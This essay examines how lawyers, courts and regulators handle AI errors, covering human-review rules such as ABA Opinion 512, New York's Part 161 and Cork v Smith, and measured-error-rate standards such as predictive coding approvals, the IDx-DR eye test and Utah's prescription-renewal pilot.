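Demir tested how easily models cite the wrong real case by showing them a passage from a court opinion and asking which of several legal rulings it was citing. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the right ruling with a similar one from another case and offered "none of these" as an option. Six generative models, mostly cheap ones, still picked a wrong ruling in 38% to 86% of those items. If new models stop inventing cases but keep choosing the wrong real ones, the number of court decisions about AI errors could fall while many filings still contain errors.

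Some bad advice contains no citations. In Escher, Elliott and colleagues' *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), four attorneys reviewed 40 conversations in which chatbots answered questions based on real court cases about immigration, foreclosure and personal injury. Their main concerns were that the chatbots didn't ask for essential facts and still invited people to rely on the answers, not that the chatbots invented authorities. In immigration cases, some of the suggested steps would have made migrants more visible to the officials trying to deport them. A migrant deported after following that advice would probably never appear in the register, because no false citation would have reached a court.

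## Rules that require a person to review the output

The lawyers in *Mata* and *Withers* broke duties that predate language models. A lawyer who signs a court filing has long had to answer for what it contains, whoever drafted it. Most rules on professional use of AI extend that duty. Professionals may use the tool, but they must check its output and answer for the result.

### ABA Formal Opinion 512

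Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, lawyers must verify an AI tool's output, and how much they must verify depends on the tool and the task. They also need a reasonable understanding of the tool's "capabilities and limitations", though they may draw on other people's expertise. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own rules for lawyers.

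According to the ABA, a tool made for legal work, or one that performs a narrow task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's earlier experience with the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". An article in the National Law Review notes that the Mississippi Bar copied this passage word for word into its own guidance, and argues that both organizations are wrong.

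The allowance is sensible for generating ideas, since a lawyer who likes an idea will research it before using it, but it is harder to defend for legal research. Experience with a tool is good evidence only if the lawyer checked the earlier answers. Even if a lawyer has fully checked 50 answers and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three. A lawyer who read the 50 answers without checking them has learned much less. A lawyer who starts checking less also collects less of the evidence needed to justify doing so.

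A lawyer's experience with a tool may also come from a different task. Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, describes a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and now uses it to draft arguments from long ones. The lawyer may not notice that the tasks differ in ways that affect the tool's accuracy. In *Withers*, the city's lead lawyer used research software outside the area it was designed for.

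### New York's Part 161

Part 161 of New York's court rules took effect on 1 June 2026. The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) sets a policy that all state courts should let people use AI to prepare court papers and should not require them to disclose it. The order puts the duty to check AI output in a separate model rule, which each court may choose whether to adopt.

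Under the model rule, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper must "carefully review" it and check for themselves that nothing in it, such as a case or a statute, is invented. A signature on the paper certifies that the person did this review and that the paper contains no invented material. The certification doesn't cover other kinds of error, so a brief that misdescribes a real case or leaves out the controlling one could still comply with the rule.

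Older rules against false statements and frivolous arguments cover some of those other errors. Mondaq's *The more things change the more they stay the same* reports that the committee that proposed the new model rule argued these duties were already "manifestly applicable" to papers prepared with AI. The rule mostly explains how they apply to someone using AI. It applies equally to people who represent themselves, many of whom have never checked a legal citation.

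New York's courts are stricter with their own staff than with the lawyers who appear before them. Williams reports that the courts' interim policy for staff classifies general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal research and writing because they may produce incorrect or fabricated citations and analysis. Lawyers may use these tools if they check the results.

### Cork v Smith

In an English case, three lawyers had a chance to look up a short rule, and it seems that none of them did. Judge Mullen, in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), describes what happened when the law firm Pinsent Masons made a routine application to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to someone else. The judge asked what power the court had to release a liquidator from liability. A junior lawyer put the question to the firm's AI tool, which produced an invented text for Rule 12.37(5) of the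 insolvency rules. The real Rule 12.37(5) concerns who may apply. The firm sent its reply on 30 March 2026:

1. Shortly after noon, the junior lawyer sent a senior associate and a partner a draft letter quoting the invented text.
2. At 1.10 pm, the partner replied that the documents looked "good to go". He hadn't checked the rule.
3. At 2.10 pm, the senior associate approved the letter after a cursory look, because the partner had already approved it.
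4. Between 2.27 and 2.42 pm, the junior lawyer asked the tool again for the exact wording. It repeated the invented text, with several recommendations to verify it on the government's legislation website, which would take "a few minutes".
5. At 2.51 pm, the junior lawyer sent the letter to the court, with the quotation marks removed but the invented text still there.

The judge looked up the rule and found that the quoted text didn't exist. The firm then sent a second letter, also drafted with AI, claiming that the passage was a summary, not a quotation. Mullen found both letters misleading. He publicly criticised the firm and the two senior lawyers, and thought the solicitors' regulator should investigate next. He considered contempt proceedings against the junior lawyer but decided they would be disproportionate. An honest explanation and an apology in the second letter might have ended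 the matter.

Neither senior lawyer knew that the junior had used AI, but the judge held that they should have checked the text anyway. He relied on *Ayinde*, a 2025 High Court ruling that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources. That duty also applies to lawyers who rely on a colleague's research, just as it would if a trainee had done the work without AI.

Two approvals added almost no protection here because they weren't independent. The partner trusted the junior lawyer, and the senior associate trusted the partner. Nobody contests applications of this kind, so there was no opposing lawyer to spot the mistake either.

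### Accountants and the EU AI Act

The same principle applies to accountants as to lawyers. In *AI in practice* (2026), David Menzies of ICAS, the Scottish professional body for chartered accountants, calls *Cork v Smith* a clear warning to professionals. He writes that technology may support their work but doesn't reduce their responsibility for accuracy, integrity or ethical decisions. His article is professional guidance, not an auditing standard.

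Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that a person can oversee them effectively while they are in use. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The amended timetable, set out on Holistic AI's *Article 113*, has two start dates:

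| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by EU product safety law, such as those in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The date for the listed uses had been 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The European Parliament and Council's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the heavier-than-expected compliance burden partly to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It also relaxes a separate duty on training, so that organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

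A tool that drafts contracts or tax advice for a private firm will usually fall outside both categories, so Article 14 matters more to hospitals and employers than to most lawyers and accountants. Its reference to automation bias is welcome, but the trial in Pakistan with doctors trained to use AI suggests that awareness of the bias isn't enough to prevent it.

### Why regulators choose this standard

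The strongest argument for requiring human review is that it keeps a person responsible. An AI system can't pay a fine, lose a licence or apologise to a client. If professionals could blame the tool, they would have less reason to check its output, and clients would often have to seek compensation from a vendor whose contract limits its liability.

Enforcing the standard also takes very little technical knowledge. Judge Mullen didn't need to know how the AI tool worked, or even whether anyone had used one, to see that the quoted rule didn't exist. The same is true of invented cases.

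A requirement for human review can also stay the same when the technology changes. A rule that approved particular models, or set a maximum error rate for them, would need revision whenever vendors replaced them. Williams notes that the New York City Bar keeps its guidance general for this reason.

Opinion 512 loses some of these advantages by allowing lawyers to check less. A lawyer can follow a duty to check everything without knowing anything about the model, but checking less makes sense only if the lawyer knows how often the tool fails at the task. That knowledge can go out of date when the vendor changes the model.

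Responsibility also improves checking only if the expected penalty is large enough. Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour and can save two hours, or $600, by skipping a check. A fine of $3,000, the median in the American register entries that gave a figure, outweighs that saving only if the chance of being fined is more than one in five. For most lawyers, the risk of losing clients or their licence is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

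Courts can find it hard to tell whether a review took place, unless an obvious error shows that it didn't. A New York judge cited by Williams concluded that the only evidence currently available to courts is evidence of process, such as earlier drafts and records of what people asked the AI. *Cork v Smith* depended on 59 pages of such records. They showed in detail how the review had failed, but only after the judge had found the error himself.

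### Procedures in place of error rates

Williams analysed ten sets of documents on the use of AI in New York's courts, including court rules, ethics opinions and training materials. He found that they repeatedly call for information nobody has. Training materials tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate" and whether that rate is acceptable. Another document advises legal aid organisations to set their own baselines for error rates. Yet the state bar association concedes that independent studies and benchmarks aren't available.

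Williams argues that the institutions have filled this gap with procedures: training courses, checklists, written policies, small pilots and certificates of review. These are easy to audit. But a certificate records that someone reviewed a document, not that the review would have caught an error. He thinks three quantities have to be measured before anyone can decide how much to rely on a tool:

- **Frequency:** how often the tool makes a particular kind of error.
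- **Severity:** how much harm the error does.
- **Detectability:** how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm.

The invented figures below show why frequency alone can mislead. They cover 100 AI-drafted briefs.

| Kind of error | Errors in the drafts | Share that review misses | Errors that reach the court | Harm per error | Total harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented case | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
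| Real case misdescribed | 20 | 40% | 8 | $5,000 | $40,000 |
| Controlling case missing | 5 | 90% | 4.5 | $20,000 | $90,000 |

Omitted cases are the rarest error in the drafts, but they do the most harm because reviewers seldom catch them. A firm that looked only at frequency would focus on misdescribed cases, while one that followed the wording of New York's model rule would focus on invented ones. According to Williams, existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools made errors at particular times, but not how serious the errors were or how easy they were to detect.

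People with the fewest resources have to fill the gap. Low-income Americans get no help or too little for 92% of their civil legal problems, so an AI system may be their only source of legal advice. If they file a document it wrote, they may also have to certify it, but Williams found no research on whether they can judge its quality.

His *Withers* example is less convincing. He points out that the firm's verification policy didn't specify how much checking the tool and task required. But the city's lawyer ignored the policy, and looking up each case would have exposed the false ones. The junior lawyer in *Cork v Smith* didn't need an error rate either, since the tool's own answers included a recommendation to check the rule. Better evidence would help professionals who are willing to check decide where to spend their time, but it would do much less for those who don't check at all.

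### Caveats that disappear between drafts

Williams's objection is much stronger for omissions, since careful reading of a document can't reveal what its author left out. An article on Mondaq describes how this can happen in tax and accounting work without any tool producing an obviously false statement. Someone uses AI to draft a technical note, then summarise it, rewrite it for the client and shorten it for the client's board, and an assumption may be lost at any stage.

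For example, a note might state that a tax relief applies if the company has owned certain shares for a year, while the board paper states only that the relief applies. A director who reads the paper can't tell that a condition is missing. Checking the paper for style, grammar and consistency wouldn't reveal the omission, and the paper's statement is true if the company meets the condition.

In this case the adviser doesn't have to redo the work, because the earlier draft still contains the condition. The adviser can list the assumptions in the original note and look for each one in every later version. If the first draft left the condition out, this won't work, and someone has to go back to the tax code and the facts.

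### The verification-value paradox

Checking AI output can use up the time that AI saves. Legal writers call this the verification-value paradox. The net saving is the hours the work would take without AI, minus the hours spent getting a draft from the tool, checking it and correcting it.

Suppose a lawyer would spend 10 hours on a brief that cites 30 cases: three hours finding the cases, four reading them and three writing. With AI, the lawyer would get a draft in half an hour. Each row below adds a check to those above it.

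| Check | Added time | Total time with AI | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read and correct the draft | 1 h | 1.5 h | 8.5 h |
| Look up all 30 cases (2 minutes each) | 1 h | 2.5 h | 7.5 h |
| Read the passages cited (8 minutes each) | 4 h | 6.5 h | 3.5 h |
| Search for cases the draft missed | 3 h | 9.5 h | 0.5 h |

Looking up the cited cases takes little time and should catch the errors that courts most often punish. Checking the whole AI draft leaves a saving of only half an hour, because the lawyer still has to read the cases and so do most of the research that writing the brief by hand would have required.

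A more accurate tool doesn't solve this by itself. If the share of wrong citations falls from 5% to 1%, the lawyer still has to look up all 30 cases, because nothing in the draft marks the wrong ones. The lawyer saves more only by checking less, and doing that responsibly requires the evidence that Williams finds missing. In a 2026 survey Williams cites, 83% of in-house legal leaders couldn't measure whether their spending on AI was working.

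*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (Hua, 2026) predicts that checking, not writing, will become the main limit on how much knowledge workers can produce. The prediction is based on argument rather than measurement, but it fits what happened at the software company that told its developers to double their output. The developers did so, and people reviewed a smaller share of the changes.

### Work that is easier to check than to do

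The usual reply is that checking an answer often takes much less time than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. Only some professional tasks are this much faster to check than to do.

| Task | Checking compared with doing the task | What the check can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a case that supports a given point | Much quicker: look it up and read the passage | A better case, or one that goes the other way |
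| Adding up or reconciling accounts | Much quicker: recalculate with ordinary software | Missing or false entries |
| Proving a formal statement | Almost free: run a proof assistant | A statement that doesn't mean what its author intended |
| Summarising a long case file | About as slow, if omissions matter: read the file | Whatever the reader overlooks |
| Advising whether any law forbids a plan | About as slow: repeat the research | Whatever the second search overlooks |

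Checking an AI system's answer saves time when the answer contains everything the checker needs, or names a source the checker can consult quickly. It doesn't save time when the answer implies that nothing else is relevant, because the checker then has to search everything the system should have searched. Doing both searches can still be worthwhile, since the tool may find cases the lawyer would have missed.

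Williams suggests splitting up a job and giving the tool only the parts where its accuracy is known and someone can check the results. In the example above, the lawyer could spend seven hours finding and reading the cases, have the tool write a draft from them in half an hour, and spend an hour checking and correcting it against their notes. That comes to 8.5 hours, an hour less than having the tool do everything and checking it fully. The brief could still lack a case that the lawyer's search missed, as it could have before AI.

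## Standards that require a measured error rate

Some fields allow people to rely on a system once someone has measured its error rate and found it low enough, because checking less is responsible only when the failure rate is known. American courts have accepted software for finding documents on roughly this basis since 2012, and in 2018 the US medical regulator accepted an eye test that works without a doctor.

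### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an AI system gets a share *p* of items wrong and each error that gets through costs *L*. A check costs *c* and catches a share *d* of the errors. On average, checking an item prevents *p* × *d* × *L* of harm, so it pays for itself when

*p* > *c*/(*d* × *L*).

If a check costs $20 and catches 80% of errors, and an error costs $5,000, the threshold is 20/(0.8 × 5,000), or 0.5%.

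| Cost of an error | Error rate above which a $20 check pays |
| --- | --- |
| $500 | 5% |
| $5,000 | 0.5% |
| $500,000 | 0.005% |

The acceptable error rate depends on how the output is used, so the same tool can need checking for one job but not for another. Williams points out that a lawyer can tolerate more invented citations in an exploratory memo than in a filed brief.

The formula leaves out a lot. Some harms, such as deportation or a missed cancer, don't have a sensible price. The person who pays for the check may not be the one who suffers from the error, so a firm that counts only its own losses will check too little. The catch rate may fall as errors become rarer and reviewers get bored. The cost of a check also has to include time spent on false alarms. Williams cites a test of automatic citation checkers in which the most sensitive one found 83% of the errors but flagged more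 correct citations than incorrect ones.

The formula also doesn't show whether the system is worth using at all. If the system is wrong a third of the time, its output is clearly worth checking, but doing the work without the system might be better.

### Software that finds documents for lawsuits

Before a trial in the United States, each side usually has to hand over documents the other side requests. A company may have millions of emails, most of them irrelevant. Since around 2010, lawyers have used software to sort them. An experienced lawyer marks a few thousand documents as relevant or not, and the software learns from those decisions to classify the rest. Lawyers call this predictive coding or technology-assisted review.

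A search's recall is the share of all the relevant documents that it found, and its precision is the share of the documents it selected that are relevant. A recall of 75% means that the search missed a quarter of the relevant documents. Because the rejected documents still exist, a lawyer can read a random sample of them to measure these omissions.

Without such a measurement, people can be badly wrong about how much they have found. In 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron asked experienced lawyers and paralegals to search 40,000 documents about a train accident until they had at least 75% of the relevant ones. The searchers thought they had reached that level, but on average they had found 20%.

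The study that did most to change lawyers' minds was by Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*. It used data from a 2009 research exercise built around 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron:

1. Lawyers wrote a mock lawsuit with several requests for documents, on subjects such as the shredding of files and gambling on football.
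2. Two teams, one from the company H5 and one from the University of Waterloo, used software and some human review to find the documents for five of these requests.
3. Law students and professional document reviewers read a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request and marked the relevant ones.
4. The teams could appeal against any of those decisions, and a senior lawyer's ruling on each appeal was final. The corrected decisions became the ground truth.

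Grossman and Cormack then scored both the teams and the human reviewers against the corrected decisions. They used the samples to estimate how the reviewers would have done on the whole collection.

| | Software-assisted teams | People reading everything (estimated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average recall | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| Range of recall across the five requests | 67.3% to 86.5% | 25.2% to 79.9% |
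| Average precision | 84.7% | 31.7% |
| Share of documents that a person had to read | 1.9% | 100% |

Chance could explain the difference in average recall but not the difference in precision. So the study is good evidence that software can find relevant documents as well as human reviewers do and exclude irrelevant ones better, with about a fiftieth of the reading.

Most of the reviewers' omissions were plain mistakes. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that reviewers had missed on two of the requests and judged only 4% of them debatable. For example, a professional reviewer had marked a document as irrelevant to a request about shredding, even though an employee wrote in it that they would be shredding until 11 am.

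These results call for caution, partly because Cormack took part in the Waterloo effort, which handled four of the five requests. The senior lawyer who ruled on the appeals had also answered the teams' questions about what counted as relevant, although the reviewers had that lawyer's written guidelines. The Waterloo team's members read every document they submitted, so people were still checking for errors of commission. Two skilled teams with good software did well in the study, but that doesn't mean any firm with any product would.

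### The first court approvals

*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (Peck, 2012) appears to be the first court opinion approving predictive coding. Five women had sued an advertising group and its public relations firm, MSL, for sex discrimination. Both sides accepted the method for searching about three million emails but disagreed about how to use it.

Under the plan, MSL's lawyers would read 2,399 random documents to help train the software, a sample large enough to estimate the share of relevant emails to within two percentage points. They would then correct the software over seven rounds, reading at least 500 documents each time. Finally, they would read another 2,399 documents drawn at random from those the software had rejected. The women's lawyers could see every non-privileged document MSL's lawyers had read and how they had marked it.

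MSL wanted to review only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at a cost of about $200,000. Judge Peck refused to fix a cut-off before seeing the results, since stopping there might leave out many important documents. The women's lawyers wanted to fix in advance how many relevant documents could turn up in the final sample before the search failed. Peck refused that too, reasoning that a single "smoking gun" among the rejected documents might require more searching, while several that added nothing new might not matter. His reasoning makes sense, because an error rate doesn't measure how serious the errors are, but his refusals meant that neither side knew in advance what would count as good enough.

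Even if the final sample of 2,399 rejected documents had contained no relevant ones, the rule of three would have put the upper bound on the share that were relevant at about 0.125%. Among nearly three million rejected documents, that could still be some 3,700 relevant ones. If the case had only 10,000 relevant documents altogether, missing 3,700 would be a serious failure.

A Virginia case the same year came closer to a fixed standard. Three airport hangars had collapsed in a snowstorm, and the owners expected to have to search more than two million documents. In Landow Aviation's *Memorandum in Support of Motion for Protective Order* of April 2012, they estimated that reading them all would take 20,000 hours and cost $2 million. They proposed to use software instead and continue until sampling showed a recall of at least 75%. They justified that threshold by comparing it with the 59.3%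 recall that Grossman and Cormack had found for human reviewers.

The other parties objected, and according to Verga, in *Reported Results in Global Aerospace, Technology-Assisted Review Series Part 4*, this was the first time a judge approved the method over such objections. The judge's one-paragraph order, quoted in *Virginia State Court Judge Allows Defendants to Use Predictive Coding*, let the owners go ahead and left the other side free to object once it had the documents. The 75% figure was therefore the owners' proposal, not a legal threshold set by the judge.

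Unusually, the results became public. eDiscovery Daily Blog's *Is 31,000 Missed Relevant Documents an Acceptable Outcome?* relays press reports that the software selected about 173,000 of 1.3 million documents. Lawyers checked about 400 of those and found 80% relevant. In a sample of the rejected documents, 2.9% were possibly relevant.

| | Documents | Share relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
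| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected by the software | 173,000 | 80% | 138,400 |
| Rejected by the software | 1,127,000 | 2.9% | 32,700 |

These figures imply a recall of 138,400 out of 171,100, or about 81%, which is above 75%. But if the second sample also had about 400 documents, the true recall could be anywhere from about 73% to 91% by chance alone. The search probably still did better than human reviewers, who at a recall of 59.3% would have missed about 70,000 documents instead of 33,000.

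By 2015, the argument was largely over. In *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, Peck (2015) wrote that it was now "black letter law" that courts would let a party that wanted to use such software on its own documents do so. He added that courts should not hold software to a higher standard than keyword searches or human review, because the cost of arguing about it would discourage people from using it. The standard that emerged is therefore a comparison with the alternatives, supported by sampling. Neither of Peck's opinions set a recall figure that every search must reach.

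### A test for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, which can cause blindness if it isn't caught in time. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the sale of IDx-DR, a system that looks for this damage in photographs of the eye. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and no doctor has to interpret them. The system's result is an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in 12 months.

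Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and his colleagues tested the system at ten primary care sites. They compared its answers with those of an expert reading centre, which graded more detailed images of the same eyes. The trial had preset targets for sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that the system detects, and specificity, the share of patients without the disease that it clears.

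| | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Both results beat their targets, though the interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the true sensitivity could be somewhat lower than the target. The system gave no result for 33 of 852 patients because it couldn't get good enough images.

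The test's published percentages are adjusted for how the researchers recruited patients, but the raw counts show what a doctor would have seen. The system missed 25 of the 198 patients who had the disease and wrongly referred 65 of the 621 who didn't. Of the patients it cleared, 4.3% had the disease, and of those it referred, 27% didn't.

Those last two figures depend on how common the disease is among the patients tested. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have the disease, and the system detects the same share of them, and clears the same share of the others, as in the raw counts. About 1.5% of the patients it clears will then have the disease, and just over half of those it refers won't. A buyer therefore needs to know how common the disease is locally as well as the trial results.

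The FDA could accept these error rates partly because a wrongly referred patient sees a specialist, who finds nothing, and a wrongly cleared patient is supposed to come back in a year. Many people with diabetes skip their eye examinations, so without this imperfect test they may not be tested at all.

The precedent has spread slowly. The FDA cleared two rival systems, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022, but both were for the same disease. By the end of 2024, the agency's public list included about 1,000 AI devices, most of which assisted a clinician who still made the decision.

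### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced that it would let an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor deciding each one. The state has an office that can relax its rules for companies testing AI, and Utah made an agreement with the company Doctronic. The system asks patients about their health and their medicines, then renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. The scheme covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions and excludes riskier ones, such as opioid painkillers.

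The system is released in stages. Doctors review its first 250 prescription renewals in each class of medicine, and once it has built up that record under supervision, it can renew prescriptions in that class on its own.

A batch of 250 is enough to reveal a common problem but not a rare one. If the doctors find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1.2%, or 120 in every 10,000 renewals. That might be acceptable if the errors are unnecessary refusals, but not if they cause dangerous drug interactions. A class also contains several drugs, and if most of the first 250 patients take the most popular one, the batch would provide little evidence about the others.

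Doctronic had also told the state that its system's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. But a plan that matches a doctor's can still be wrong, and treating a new complaint is a different task from renewing a prescription. The 250 supervised renewals are more relevant evidence because they come from the task the system will do.

### Why a brief is harder to measure

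In all three precedents, the system chooses from a very short list of answers. A brief can contain almost anything.

| | Document review | Diabetic eye test | Legal brief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the system decides | Relevant or not | Refer or test again in a year | What to argue and what to cite |
| What it works on | A fixed set of documents | Photographs of adults with diabetes | Any dispute and any area of law |
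| Where the right answer comes from | A lawyer reads the document | Experts grade more detailed images | Good lawyers may disagree |
| How testers find omissions | They sample the rejected documents | They examine the patients it cleared | They repeat the research |

The last row is probably the biggest obstacle. The software in the Virginia case produced a set of rejected documents that anyone could sample. A language model that omits the controlling case leaves no list of the cases it considered, and the body of law it should have searched is far too large to sample the same way.

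The uniqueness of each brief, which Williams also raises, is less of an obstacle. Each patient's eye is unique too, and the FDA still accepted a rate measured on other people's eyes. It could do so because the question was clear and experts could establish the answer at a reasonable cost. The same is true of some questions about a brief, such as whether a cited case exists or whether a quotation matches the original, but not of whether the brief makes the best available argument.

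### Testing one task at a time

The main proposal in Williams's research agenda is to measure the parts of a job separately. He wants rates of specific errors, such as invented citations, misquotations and misstated holdings, for each combination of tool and task, with each user setting their own limit for each task. Existing tests don't supply these rates. LegalBench, a well-known collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks, measures whether a model can do things like identify a type of contract clause, but not how often the briefs and memos that lawyers produce with a model contain errors.

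The documents in public tests may also look nothing like a firm's own files. A model that does well on clean text may do badly on a 500-page scanned record. Williams therefore proposes a test kit that any firm or legal aid office could run on its own documents without sending them elsewhere. The kit would record the conditions of each test, including the task, the length and type of the documents, the jurisdiction and the version of the tool. Without these details, a lawyer can't tell whether a good result applies to the case at hand.

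Test results also go out of date, so Williams wants new tests whenever the tool, the law or the test data changes. He cites a proposal for a quarterly legal benchmark. Similarly, under guidance the FDA finalised in 2024, a medical device manufacturer can get a plan for future changes approved in advance, including the tests each new version must pass.

Repeated testing is expensive, and the checking formula shows roughly when it is worth the cost. In the earlier example, a firm's checks cost $20 each and its errors cost $5,000 each. Checking there costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below 0.5%. Showing that a tool is below that rate takes 600 checks that find no errors. These checks have to be more thorough than usual, and at an assumed $50 each, they would cost $30,000.

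A tool with a true error rate of 0.2% is well below the threshold, but it has only a 30% chance of getting through 600 items without an error. A tool with a rate of 0.05% has a 74% chance. If it passes, the firm saves $20 on each item it doesn't check and loses an average of $2 from errors that checking would have caught. At a net saving of $18 an item, the test pays for itself after about 1,700 items. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, a firm that handles fewer than about 1,700 items a quarter would do better to keep checking everything.

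Small firms could share the cost by pooling their results if their work is similar enough. Someone would still have to decide what the right answers are, and for open-ended legal writing this is the most expensive step. A firm might instead use a cheaper measure, such as how often its lawyers accept the tool's drafts unchanged, but Williams warns that a high acceptance rate could mean either that the tool is reliable or that the reviewers are lenient.

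Testing also misses some failures. Outsiders can usually see only a commercial tool's output, not how the tool works, so Williams says the failure rate they measure should be treated as a minimum. This is another reason to keep sampling the work after a tool has passed.

### Proposed Rule 707 and Article 15

Two pieces of lawmaking would require evidence of reliability from AI systems more generally. The first is proposed Rule 707 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence. When an expert testifies in federal court, the existing Rule 702 requires the judge to decide whether the expert used enough data and reliable methods, and applied them reliably. Judges may consider whether a method has a known error rate. Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to machine output offered without an expert witness, such as a program's reconstruction of a car crash. It would exempt simple scientific instruments.

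The federal rules committee published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and the comment period ended in February 2026. Williams's 2026 analysis still lists it as a proposed rule. To take effect, the rule would need approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress could block it.

Even if adopted, Rule 707 won't apply to most of the work lawyers do with AI. It doesn't cover briefs, because they are argument rather than evidence. It probably wouldn't affect document searches either. In *Da Silva Moore*, the women's lawyers argued that the predictive coding plan had to satisfy Rule 702, and Peck rejected this because Rule 702 governs what a jury may hear, not how a party finds its documents.

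Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to maintain it throughout their use. Developers must state the level of accuracy, and the measure they used, in the system's instructions. Article 15 has the same delayed start dates as the Act's rules on human oversight.

The article doesn't set a maximum error rate, and it would be hard to write one that suited both a hiring tool and a medical device. It leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until those exist, a developer could choose an easy test and publish a high score. Before relying on the score in the instructions, a hospital would need to find out which patients the developer tested the system on, and how many.
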